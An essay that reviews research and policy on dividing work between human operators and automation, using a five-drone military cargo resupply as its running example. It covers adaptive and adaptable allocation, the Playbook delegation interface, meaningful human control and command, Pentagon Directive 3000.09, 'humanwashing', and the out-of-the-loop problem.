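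Some critics object to calling machines teammates. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that people still disagree about whether a machine becomes a teammate when people can observe, predict and direct it, and that the language of collaboration may give machines credit that belongs to people. Klein and colleagues were themselves cautious, comparing the machine team members they could foresee to a young child or a novice. The method doesn't depend on the word, though, because an operator needs to know how long a drone will wait for an answer whether it is a teammate or a tool.

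The lack of controlled comparisons is the most serious objection. Defenders can fairly say that no one will pay to build a whole robot twice, once with the method and once without, but a drone unit could compare smaller pieces. It could keep the drones and landing software the same and deliberately weaken the link over a training ground. Operators would get the waiting drone and still picture on half of the approaches and ordinary video on the rest. The unit could then count misplaced loads, needless returns and seconds spent hovering to test whether that part of the design was worth including. To test the method itself, the unit would also need several designers to work on the same problem, some with the interdependence table and some without.

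## The view that the division should change while the mission runs

A division of work set before take-off can vary by phase. In the phase table for the cargo drones, the operator decides on recalls during transit, and software decides while the operator is landing a drone. But these switches are also planned in advance, so if one drone loses power while the operator is still working out why another has left its route, the same person has to handle both problems. Supporters of dynamic allocation want the division to respond to what happens during the mission.

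The engineer William Rouse described an early version of this view in 1988, under the name adaptive aiding. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, Rouse wanted automation to help only when people could not meet the job's demands without it. When the pressure eases, people should get the work back, because having too little to do also harms performance.

In adaptive allocation, the machine changes who does what, while in adaptable allocation, the person does. An autopilot that engages when the pilot's heart rate climbs is adaptive, and one that engages when the pilot presses a button is adaptable, even if both then fly the aircraft the same way.

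### What sets off a switch

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists four triggers for adaptive allocation: critical events, the operator's measured performance, physiological signals, and a model of the operator. A system can combine them. A scheduled phase change is simpler than any of these, since nobody has to measure or predict anything about the operator.

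| Trigger | Example with five cargo drones | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled phase change | Drone two reaches its landing place, so software handles faults on the other four | Ignores how busy the operator really is |
| Critical event | Drone four detects jamming, so software reroutes it | The operator may already be dealing with it |
| Measured performance | The operator leaves two alarms unanswered for 30 seconds | Performance has to drop before help arrives |
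| Physiological signals | Heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | Shelling nearby also raises the heart rate |
| Model of the operator | Software predicts that a diagnosis will overrun into the next landing | The prediction may be wrong for this operator |

Models have the advantage that they can predict performance. Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023), in *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, propose using one to predict how a person will perform and what would happen if that person lost a task. A performance trigger detects only that someone is doing badly now, which doesn't establish that taking a task away would help.

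The designer also has to choose what changes. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify triggers separately from the ways a system can modify its behaviour. Software that holds back minor alarms might help an overloaded drone operator as much as software that takes over a task. A task can also be reassigned only in part. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared complete with partial reallocation, using performance and heart rate as triggers.

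One experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo review suggests that partial help should begin with information rather than recommendations. Participants in a simulated battle had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. Software listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. In some conditions it also recommended what to do, by ranking every option, offering the top three or naming the best. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the list alone did. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the list alone. Wrong recommendations did more harm when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time, probably because people had less reason to check it.

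Software that detects an overloaded operator should therefore start by collecting and sorting information, if the operator still has time to use it. During transit, it could sort the five drones by remaining battery. During a landing, an operator who can't look away from drone two can't use a better display of drone four, so the software has to make the decision about drone four or leave it unmade.

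### Who should do the switching

The argument for adaptive allocation is that delegating adds to the operator's work. To hand over a task, an overloaded operator has to notice the overload, choose something to give up and issue the command. An operator who looks away from a landing for ten seconds to delegate the handling of a fault may miss a soldier walking under the drone. People can also misjudge their own workload, which is one reason why Frame, Boydstun and Lopez (2019), in *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations*, favour physiological measures. These are available continuously, even when the operator isn't pressing anything.

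Charles Billings and David Woods objected in 1994 that such a system may become less predictable. If software starts rerouting drone four just as the operator is ordering it home, the operator sees the drone turn the wrong way and has to work out both the original fault and who is in charge. Authority also becomes unclear, since the operator may be answerable for a decision they didn't know the software had taken over.

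In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) conclude that the person should be the one to change the division of work, much as a manager delegates to staff. They expect this to improve situation awareness and balance workload, because supervisors know what they have delegated.

This assumes that people delegate well, but some evidence suggests they do not. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports that operators performed better at a level of automation the experimenters assigned than when they could choose one, and warns that the amount of control people want may differ from the amount they need. In five other experiments with 154 people, about 95 per cent of participants had a favourite level, usually in the middle of the range, and used it more than half the time. They may have had good reasons, but people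 who mostly stay at one setting are not adjusting the division much as conditions change.

A compromise is to share the authority to switch. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which the person and the computer each suggest switches for the other to approve. Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, also propose that the two choose together, because operational experience suggests that neither can manage the switching alone. But an overloaded operator still has to read and answer each suggestion, and during a landing the prompt could do as much harm as the problem it is meant to solve.

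### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman propose an interface called Playbook to reduce the effort of delegating. A supervisor names a play and software works out the individual actions, much as a sports captain can call a rehearsed play without telling each player where to run.

This requires the supervisor and the software to share a model of the work in which each play divides into tasks, and each task into smaller ones. The supervisor can give instructions at any level of that hierarchy and leave the levels below to the software. Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations across these tasks, instead of a single number for the whole system.

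Two calls for the cargo mission might look like this:

| | Transit: "Detour" | Delivery: "Deliver" |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Minute 20: another unit reports jamming in the eastern corridor | Minute 29: drone two arrives over its landing place |
| Drones | Three, four and five; the others have already passed the jamming | Two |
| Operator specifies | Stay west of the river; keep 30 per cent of the battery in reserve | Land at the marked spot; wait at 60 metres for approval; go home after one minute without an answer |
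| Software works out | Routes, heights and spacing | Speed of descent and correction for wind |
| Permission for the other drones | No change | Software may hold or recall them until drone two has climbed away |

The transit call is short because the operator cares only that the drones avoid the jamming and can still get home. An operator with more time could also choose the crossing point or the order of the drones. The delivery call is more detailed because nobody can retrieve a misplaced load. Its approval step suits a link that fails close to the ground. With a good link, the operator could instead fly the whole descent manually.

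The last line of the delivery call also helps settle the dispute over who should switch. In it, the operator authorises the software to take over other decisions at a particular moment and for a limited time. When drone four turns for home two minutes later, the operator may wish it had stayed but should understand why it left.

Operators can also change a play after it begins. Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues (2020), in *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson*, explore doing this with commands called "audibles". If the jamming spreads across the river, the operator could call an audible to move the detour further west without restarting the play.

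Playbook works less well when no play fits. "Detour" assumes the jamming stays in one place, so it may send drones back and forth if the jammer is on a truck. Researchers have identified several kinds of poor fit and worry that people who rely on plays may become complacent or lose the skill to manage without them. The operator therefore also needs to be able to give individual instructions, which is one more skill to learn and practise.

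### Testing plays and fixed roles

The main test of delegation used RoboFlag, a computer game in which a player's team of robots tries to capture the flag of an equally large opposing team. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple form of Playbook. In the first, the interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, players did best when they could combine plays with manual control through waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

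The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how detailed the player's commands could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces were better with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight, perhaps because players had no time to use the extra choices. Five cargo drones is between those two numbers, so a unit with five would have to test its own interface. The experiments compared flexible delegation with more restricted delegation, so they can't show whether a person or software should do the switching.

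Agreeing on roles in advance can avoid some of the work of delegating. In a US Air Force base-defence study from 2019, 24 people each completed four 30-minute trials in which they managed several simulated unmanned vehicles with a teammate. The teammate was another person for some participants and software for others. Participants supervised the teammate in the operator-driven arrangement, while in the role-driven arrangement the two worked as a team with separate roles.

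Role-driven teams did better on every performance measure and had less workload. The study found no difference in performance between teams with a software partner and all-human teams, but it split only 24 participants between the two and could easily have missed one. People communicated more with a human teammate than with a software one, and rated the human as more trustworthy and reliable.

The result counts against making the supervisor direct every handover, but it doesn't favour software that reassigns tasks without being asked. If anything, it favours a fixed division for the cargo drones, in which software always deals with low batteries and the operator always deals with landing sites.

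### Handing work back and taking it away

The best-known experiment on adaptive allocation gave people more work. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) asked participants in a flight simulation to track a target, manage fuel, and notice when the automation that handled the engines failed. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions, and every group missed most of the failures in the first 40 minutes.

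In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had monitored poorly did so, and in the control groups nobody did. After the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before. Operators must notice a failure before they can deal with it, though stepping in requires more than noticing.

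The first group switched at a set time, not in response to any measurement of the participant, so a fixed schedule was enough to get the benefit. In the cargo mission, the fifth drone takes off at minute 16 and the first one arrives at minute 25. The operator could use part of that gap to check positions and battery readings by hand. This is less certain to help, because the participants had spent 40 minutes with the automation before they took over. It is more likely to help on the fourth flight of a night than on the first.

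The opposite approach is to give people less to do when they are overloaded. If software detected from physiological signals that the drone operator was overloaded, it could slow the other cargo drones or have them hover until the operator finished a landing, though this would use more battery.

Extra time helps almost anyone, though, so better landings than with no aid wouldn't by themselves show that the software had picked the right moment. Researchers can test the timing by giving other participants the same pattern of switches regardless of their own physiological signals. Frame and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment of this kind, in which people did consistently better when the switches followed their own physiology.

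Changing the division when a person's performance falls below a threshold can also work. In a simulation with several unmanned vehicles, participants had to notice changes in the situation. Always-on automation helped them notice more changes and lowered their workload, but automation that turned on only if their accuracy had fallen below a threshold improved both measures more.

### A program that manages the switches

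Frame and colleagues moved the switching to a separate program, the Autonomous Manager, which divides four surveillance tasks between an analyst and automation. If their combined performance is below a set threshold, the program gives the task that is going worst to the other party. If performance is acceptable, it checks the analyst's heart rate. When the rate is too high, the program gives automation the task that the analyst is doing worst. When the rate is too low, it gives the analyst the task that automation is doing worst. The program also returns to the previous division if that worked substantially better, so that tasks don't move back and forth and confuse the analyst.

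In 10,000 simulated runs, the average score was 66.3 per cent with the manager and 50.0 per cent when the simulated analyst did everything. Leaving each task with whichever party was better at it would have scored 66.8 per cent. The report also gives the average improvement as 11.4 percentage points, although its two averages differ by 16.4.

Whichever figure is right, most of the improvement follows from how the team set up the comparison. In a preliminary calculation, they drew the average ability of the analyst and of the automation on each task at random from 0 to 100 per cent. A single draw averages 50 per cent, and the better of two averages about 67. The scores in the main simulation are almost the same, so they mostly confirm the benefit of Fitts's proposal to give each task to whichever of the two does it better.

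The stronger evidence for switching comes from runs in which both parties' abilities changed abruptly, up to six times. The average improvement stayed within one percentage point of the original result, although an assignment fixed at the start could have become wrong several times. But the analysts were simulated, so they couldn't lose track of who was doing what, as real people might.

The manager's rules could be dangerous in the cargo mission. An operator landing a drone under fire will have a fast heart rate, and if the landing is also the task going worst, the manager would take it away from the operator halfway down. A drone unit would have to prevent some tasks from being reassigned once they had begun, whatever the sensors detected.

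### Comparing the two kinds of switcher

Few experiments compare the two kinds of switching while keeping the automation the same. One did so in a simulation of multi-drone control, where the same automation and cues came on either at the operator's command or in response to physiological signals. In the first session, operators did slightly better when they controlled the switching themselves. Performance with physiological switching improved over the following sessions, so testing for only one session may underestimate a system that people need time to get used to.

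In a 2025 laboratory experiment, 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. The worker initiated changes to the robot's behaviour in one condition, the system initiated them in another, and a third condition had no changes. The results suggested that such changes could improve people's experience of the work, but did not consistently favour either the worker or the system initiating them. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Gearbox assembly also seldom requires people to handle two emergencies at once.

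The most recent flight simulation is STAR-SKY, from researchers at the French defence company Thales, the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to test how people and AI should share control. In the pilot study, participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter and had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with AI that recommended taking over but did so only if the pilot accepted.

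| Average result | No assistance | Pilot switches on autopilot | AI recommends takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mission time in minutes | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

These figures are weak evidence for having the machine suggest and the person decide. Paul and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor any test of statistical significance. Their list of the six flights runs through the three conditions and then repeats them. If everyone flew in that order, practice could account for some of the improvement from left to right. The AI could fly to the next objective, while the autopilot only controlled height and heading, so the AI may have done better because it did more, not because it chose better moments.

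Paul and colleagues recommend giving AI the fast physical actions and leaving goals and trade-offs to people, with control moving between them as conditions change. Their design would also let the AI bypass the pilot when there is too little time for a human to decide. The pilot study didn't test that arrangement, which supporters and critics of adaptive allocation disagree about most.

### Which switcher suits which conditions

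Software is the better choice to change the division of work when the operator has only seconds or can't safely look away, and when a mistaken change is easy to reverse. Holding drone four in the air for a minute during another landing meets all these conditions. The operator is the better choice when there is time to think and the decision depends on information the software lacks, such as which platoon has run out of water.

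If software takes a task from an operator who is still doing it, the two may issue conflicting orders. If it returns a task to an operator who hasn't noticed the handover, nobody does the task, which is usually worse. Software should therefore be able to take some tasks without asking but return them only when the operator accepts.

For five cargo drones, most of the overload is predictable, because it comes during the landings and everyone knows their times before take-off. Changing the division of work at the start of each landing, with authorisation through the delivery call, deals with this overload without a heart monitor and without surprising anyone. Sensors would be worth adding only if they caught overload that can't be predicted from the timetable, such as two faults at once in transit.

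A decisive experiment would keep the drones, displays and automation identical and change only who or what switches the division of work. Experienced operators would fly the simulated mission under five arrangements: switches set by mission phase, switches made by the operator, switches made by software from the operator's performance and physiology, switches suggested by software, and switches copied from another operator. *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, used the last arrangement as a control to separate the effect of good timing from the effect of switching at all. Each operator would practise all five arrangements, then fly them in random order. Some missions would include two faults at once or a false sign of overload.

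The experimenters would count misplaced loads, lost drones and needless recalls. They would also pause the simulation without warning and ask who was in charge of each drone, to test the claim that unrequested switches make this less clear. They would need about 435 deliveries, or 87 missions, in each arrangement to distinguish a 10 per cent rate of failed deliveries from a 5 per cent rate with reasonable confidence. Twenty operators could cover these if each flew five missions per arrangement. If the simulation ran only for the 28 minutes from the last take-off to the last landing, each operator would spend about 12 hours flying. Deliveries by the same operator tend to resemble one another, so the number needed would be somewhat higher, but an air force that already has the simulators could still run the experiment.

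## The view that some decisions must stay with people whatever machines can do

Under Fitts's rule, the levels of automation and the schemes for sharing or switching tasks, a division of work is judged mainly by how well it performs. These approaches would generally give the landing to software if it landed loads more accurately than the operator and the operator could still do everything else. Many philosophers, lawyers and campaigners think that some decisions should stay with people even when software performs better. For example, if there is water for only three of the five platoons that need it, a person should choose which three get it, on this view, even if software predicts better than the battalion staff which platoons can last until morning.

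### Three grounds for reserving a decision

One argument for this view is that a person should be accountable when a machine does harm. If a drone drops its load on a soldier, somebody should have to explain why, and nobody can put software on trial. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and no person can fairly answer for it. But a person can be accountable without making the decision to release the load. An officer who tested the release software, knew how often it failed and ordered its use could also answer for the accident.

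A more demanding argument rests on the moral standing of the people affected. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the position, taken by the Holy See among others, that it is wrong to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine. Better software can't answer this objection, so respecting it may mean accepting worse results. If software misplaced two loads in a hundred and the operator misplaced ten, keeping the operator would leave eight more groups of soldiers without water, and those soldiers might not feel that the decision respected them. The argument is more convincing for choosing which platoons go without, where someone has to weigh one group's lives against another's, than for choosing a flat piece of field.

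The third ground is legal duty. The laws of armed conflict require attackers to tell combatants from civilians, use proportionate force and act only from military necessity. A common objection to autonomous weapons is that robots can't make these judgements, but this objection will no longer hold if robots become able to make them. A more durable argument is that the law places duties on particular people, as it does on a ship's master. Criminal courts usually also look for knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a government can't close a responsibility gap just by naming someone to blame. Legislators can change these duties, so legal duty keeps a decision with people only while the law requires it.

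### Tracking reasons and tracing to a person

Diplomats and campaigners sum up these concerns as "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. They found it harder to agree on what the phrase means than to agree on using it. Peter Asaro and others held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Another scholar, Roorda, thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons.

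Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A process can fail to respond to reasons when, for example, agoraphobia stops people from going out to help someone in the street, even though they see a strong reason to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people, software and displays that produce a decision together as the process behind it, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

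The tracking condition requires the system to respond reliably to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is therefore what the system would have done if the facts had been different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified the pictures it was given correctly, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

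The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of driving safely but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

To satisfy the condition, the same person must understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, even though they all mean well.

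### Releasing a load at the front

Consider the design in which the operator approves a landing from 60 metres, using a still picture, and software flies the rest of the descent and releases the load. No command gets through below 20 metres. Suppose the software reliably detects people who are standing but often misses people who are lying down. The tracking condition then requires the designer to ask what would happen if the facts changed:

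| Change in the facts | What the system would do | Does it track the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The platoon moved an hour ago | The operator learns this by radio and refuses the landing | Yes, if the operator asks |
| A soldier walks under the drone at 15 metres | The software breaks off | Yes |
| A wounded soldier lies there at 15 metres | The software releases the load | No |
| At 15 metres, staff learn that another platoon needs the water more | The software releases the load | Depends on how responsive the system must be |

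The last row shows a gap in the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the required responsiveness varies with the setting, but they give no threshold. They allow designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane. This suggests a simple solution in the case of the wounded soldier. The platoon could mark out a landing square and keep everyone out of it.

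Tracing also fails if the developers know about the detector's weakness but the operator doesn't. Training the operator on examples of people the detector missed would fix this, provided the operator also accepts being answerable for the release. The operator would then be knowingly accepting the risk, though the detector would be no better.

Under these conditions, an operator who approves landings based on a green tick may not be in meaningful control. A fully automatic release could meet them if the software responded well enough to the facts and an officer understood its limits and accepted responsibility for using it. The theory therefore does more for accountability than for the moral standing of the people on the ground. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, and they regard meaningful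 control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use.

### The Pentagon's wording

American policy calls for human judgement rather than human control. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The U.S. Department of Defense says the directive aims to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

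That phrase doesn't specify who must exercise the judgement or how long before the strike. A commander might exercise it by choosing the area and type of target, leaving the rest to the weapon. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. It does require testing and senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that operators and commanders must have adequate training and doctrine, and that the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". These rules support the tracing condition because they help commanders understand what they are answering for.

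The directive governs weapons, so it wouldn't cover drones that carry water. It would apply if an American unit loaded the same drones with bombs and let software choose the targets.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and officials called the result a clarification. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it still allowed waivers of some senior reviews and left key terms ambiguous. A larger change may follow, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing and limit human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether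 the Pentagon has replaced the 2023 version.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already run fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in use. When only such rules keep a decision with people, it can pass to the machine without any change to the software.

### Command instead of control

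Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that control is the wrong thing to ask for in war. Constant oversight depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, and it slows machines whose advantage is speed. They propose borrowing from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Machines would take the subordinates' place. S. K. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, had a related idea, modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

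Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal, published in April 2026, with a fictional ground vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier:

| Phase | What the commander does | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Learns that enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air, and chooses the vehicle so that other soldiers can keep fighting | Collects the casualty and receives the soldier's vital signs |
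| Planning | Explains the purpose aloud, picks a partly covered route and puts concealment before speed; asks for a report if the risk of detection rises, and a recommendation if leaving the route adds over 5 per cent to the journey time | Offers three routes, from fast and exposed to slow and hidden, then repeats the orders back |
| Execution | Agrees to the slower speed; approves the detour when it is already under way | Slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent; finds a fallen tree and reports a detour that adds 7 per cent; cannot get the message through and goes anyway |
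| Transition | Has no part | Hands the casualty to the surgical team and reviews the mission |

The most serious moral choice comes during planning. The commander accepts a longer journey for the casualty, who is unconscious and cannot be consulted, to reduce the danger to everyone else. A person makes that choice, as the moral-standing argument requires. At the fallen tree, the vehicle alone must again weigh the casualty's time against concealment.

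Hepworth and colleagues call this disciplined initiative, meaning that a subordinate departs from the plan to serve its purpose. That is reasonable, since waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. But the vehicle is already partway through the detour when the approval arrives, and the story ends well because Hepworth and colleagues chose that ending. If the vehicle had broken down in the woods, the commander would have had to answer for a risk they had wanted to hear about first.

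The orders lacked an instruction for what to do when nobody answers. The "Deliver" call includes one, under which a cargo drone that gets no reply within a minute goes home. A commander could decide beforehand which limits a machine may exceed when it is out of contact and which it may never exceed. The 5 per cent delay is a limit it may exceed, but a drone should never release a load over someone it has detected.

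Hepworth and colleagues present command as a replacement for meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it more broadly, so that people can exercise control from far away and in advance. A well-briefed commander with a well-understood vehicle could meet both of their conditions, so the two proposals are closer than they appear.

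They differ more on who answers for the result. Hepworth and colleagues argue that human decisions always lead to a machine's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists, and they place accountability with the military unit as a whole. The tracing condition requires one person with both kinds of understanding, and a long chain may not contain anyone like that. Hepworth and colleagues also give an example of how soldiers can misunderstand a machine. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, and soldiers could easily take this for affection, when the cause is a quirk in how its algorithm weights familiar data. A commander who believed the soldiers' explanation would have trouble predicting when the vehicle would wander off.

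### When the human check is a cover

Requiring a person to approve a decision can make matters worse if the approval has no effect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". An operator with little control can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If a cargo drone releases its load on a wounded soldier and the operator had no way to stop it, investigators will still find the operator's approval in the log.

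In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse companies and governments of describing systems as having a "human in the loop" to make them sound safe, much as greenwashing makes a product sound clean, without explaining what the human does. They quote the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Some protections in European data law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation has a legal reason to add a person. The British data regulator insists that the person's input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that organisations rarely explain how they achieve that.

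Their paper is an argument about wording and doesn't measure how common the practice is. It is also more about systems that make decisions about people than about remotely operated machines, and they accept that Sheridan's supervisor is in a real control loop. Some human checks do improve results. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did better than either alone where people alone were better than the AI.

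Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. A drone unit could test this by including ten unsafe landing sites among a hundred training approaches and counting how many the operator refuses. This would also test tracking, because it shows whether the operator's decision changes when the facts change. If the operator approves all hundred, the check only adds the operator's name to the log.

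### Whether drivers felt in control

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator to study how meaningful control feels to the person meant to have it. The car kept a steady 50 kilometres an hour while the drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the software failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into their path without warning, so the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash.

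Each driver did four trials with shared control, in which driver and software both pushed on the steering wheel all the time, and four with traded control, in which a firm enough push gave the driver sole control until they relaxed. After each trial, the driver rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible, and understood by the car.

With shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failure and kept a larger safety margin. They also tended to feel more in control, but the researchers had not predicted this and treat it as a question for later studies. The traded-control version gave no warning sounds or requests to take over, so a better design might have narrowed the gap.

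The ratings were a poor guide to what drivers did. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between behaviour and feelings, but confirmed only that drivers felt less understood the more their steering conflicted with the software's. Another link was significant but opposite to the prediction, with drivers who reacted more slowly feeling *more* in control. Perhaps a late reaction needs a bigger movement of the wheel, which feels more like being in charge. With only 24 participants, mostly students and researchers, the study could easily have missed weaker links. George and colleagues stress that feeling in control doesn't show that someone has control. The car also had no understanding of the drivers, since it was following a recorded path.

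Drivers rated their responsibility as high in both modes. The researchers had told them that the software might fail and that they would need to intervene. This warning seems to have been enough for them to accept responsibility, even where the system may have made it harder to exercise. A drone operator told to answer for every release might accept responsibility just as readily, even for releases they had no chance to stop because of the radio link.

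## Whether a supervisor can still step in when automation fails

An operator who accepts responsibility for five drones may still be unable to take over one in time. Most ways of dividing the work keep a person in reserve. For example, software flies the transit and the operator deals with any drone that strays, or software chooses a landing spot and the operator rejects it if it is bad. These arrangements assume that someone who has only been watching can step in quickly. Researchers call the difficulty of doing so the out-of-the-loop problem. They disagree about how serious it is for trained professionals and whether more automation makes it worse.

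### What automation takes away from the person in reserve

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic case against relying on a human supervisor to step in when automation fails. A company automates a plant because a computer controls it better than the operators do, but keeps the operators for abnormal conditions. The operators learned to control the plant by running it, which they no longer do. When they take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary shift. Better automation gives them less practice, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

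Checking the computer's decisions is also hard. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For example, a drone operator can see that a planned route passes over a village, but can't work out in their head whether five planned routes all stay clear of each other.

A takeover can fail in several ways, which call for different remedies. One is a lapse of vigilance. Attention to a quiet display fades within about half an hour, so Bainbridge wanted alarms to monitor it, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator may stay attentive through the drones' 25-minute transit on one flight, but probably not on the sixth flight of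 a night.

An operator who is wide awake can still become complacent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on complacency among drivers of partly automated cars as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road.

Situation awareness takes time to rebuild. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A drone operator who has one minute between two landings to take over a drone can read its battery level and position, but may not discover that it has been flying into a headwind for the past ten minutes.

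Mode confusion is a mistake about what the machine is set to do. An operator may believe that drone three will wait for approval at 60 metres when someone has set it to land by itself. The drone has not malfunctioned. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation examples to argue that displays must show what the automation is doing even when it works as designed, because accidents can still happen then.

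Skill decays much more slowly than awareness but also takes longer to recover. Bainbridge describes experienced plant operators who could move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while novices overshot in both directions. An expert who has only monitored for months may perform like a novice. They then have trouble telling whether the process or their own corrections are causing the problem.

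### Laboratory experiments and nuclear control rooms

Bainbridge argued mostly from practical experience and a few studies. In 2014, a team led by Linda Onnasch tested part of that argument by analyzing 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked each experiment's designs from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. A score of +1 means that the results always rose with automation, and −1 means that they always fell.

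| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Three of the four results were statistically significant, and the workload result was just short of significance. The team called the pattern the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

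The effect was strongest in six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also selected an action. The scores were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch's team suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay better prepared to take over, and advised keeping them involved in decisions where takeover matters. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team had run both. The scores reflect only the order of the results, so −0.90 doesn't mean that performance fell by a large amount.

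In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four simulator studies of nuclear control rooms and found little sign of this trade-off. In one study from 2009, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance records, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost track, and asked experts to examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that the expected damage to performance was absent. In a 1998 study, they couldn't rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, because different reasonable formulas gave almost any order.

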